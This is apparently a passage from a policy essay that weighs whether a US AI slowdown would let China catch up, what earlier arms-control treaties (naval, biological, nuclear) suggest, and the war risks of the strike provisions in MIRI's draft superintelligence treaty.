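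Suppose the American lead is seven months and the United States halves its pace. Chinese companies would catch up in 14 months if they kept their present speed, or in 28 if they slowed by a quarter because they lacked new American models to learn from. If the United States stopped completely, they would need at least seven months to catch up, and after that there would be no American models ahead of theirs to learn from.

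Other estimates of the lag are shorter. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months and quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the lag could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that recent restrictions might stretch it to nine months. If the American government halved the country's pace and China kept its own, China would catch up in six months from a three-month lag and in 18 months from a nine-month lag. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez quotes David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk argues that if America slowed down, China would too.

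That answer will weaken if American companies succeed in stopping distillation. Chinese AI would fall further behind, but its speed would depend less on America's. If America later slowed down, it would start with a longer lead and lose it faster. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. This undermines the fear that any slowdown would hand China the lead, but it also weakens the argument that only a treaty can make a slowdown safe. A long pause would still require a treaty, because the fact that China keeps up by following closely behind the United States does not show that it could never advance alone.

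### What arms-control treaties did to earlier races

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a race to build battleships but shifted some of the rivalry to cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers of that size. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruiser fleets as well, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A cap on training compute could similarly shift spending to algorithms, or to chips for running existing models. The naval powers still avoided the expense of a battleship race for more than a decade, and governments might accept a similar result for AI if they used the time well.

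The Biological Weapons Convention is the most alarming precedent. The Soviet Union helped create it in 1972, then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its rivals had promised to give up such weapons, which made a hidden stock more valuable. But because the convention had no inspections, this case is strong evidence against relying on promises and much weaker evidence about a treaty whose inspectors can tell who is complying.

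People still disagree about whether the NPT worked. Free Beacon argues that it failed, because four countries have acquired the bomb since it was ratified, on top of the five nuclear powers recognised then. One of the four, Israel, is generally thought to have built its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed, so the count is slightly unfair. The notes to MIRI's draft say the NPT is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

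Free Beacon attributes much of the nuclear restraint to American promises to defend allies, and thinks Washington can't offer similar guarantees for AI. The guarantees did matter, but a country can more easily rely on one if a treaty also restrains its neighbours. Even if Free Beacon's account is right, it shows only that the NPT was weak. The treaty's failure to stop Pakistan and North Korea isn't evidence that it made either of them hurry.

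### Force against states outside the treaty

The clearest danger of war comes from the attacks on AI hardware that MIRI's draft treaty allows as a last resort. Article XII permits them against any state, including non-signatories, if a member has credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but members can skip these steps in an emergency. A member may decide by itself to strike, and the treaty's council reviews the decision afterwards.

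Treaty members promise not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression or retaliate for it. A state outside the treaty has made no such promise, and striking one that has nuclear weapons might start a nuclear war, which arms control is meant to prevent. MIRI accepts this risk because it thinks superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. A government that puts the chance of that at 1% would find it very hard to justify a strike on a nuclear power.

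Force can also speed up the programme it is meant to stop. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. Data centres are easier to find than some nuclear facilities, but a state that had lost one to an attack would have good reason to build the next one underground.

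The danger depends heavily on who stays out. If the United States and China both joined, few other states could come near the frontier, and refusing to sell them chips might be enough. If either stayed out, Article XII would set the members against a nuclear power. A conditional treaty delays this confrontation, because there is no pause to enforce until the trigger is met. But by then an outsider may also be close to the dangerous capability, leaving members less time to try sanctions before considering an attack. Members could lower the risk by agreeing from the start that they will deny outsiders chips but will not authorise attacks on them.
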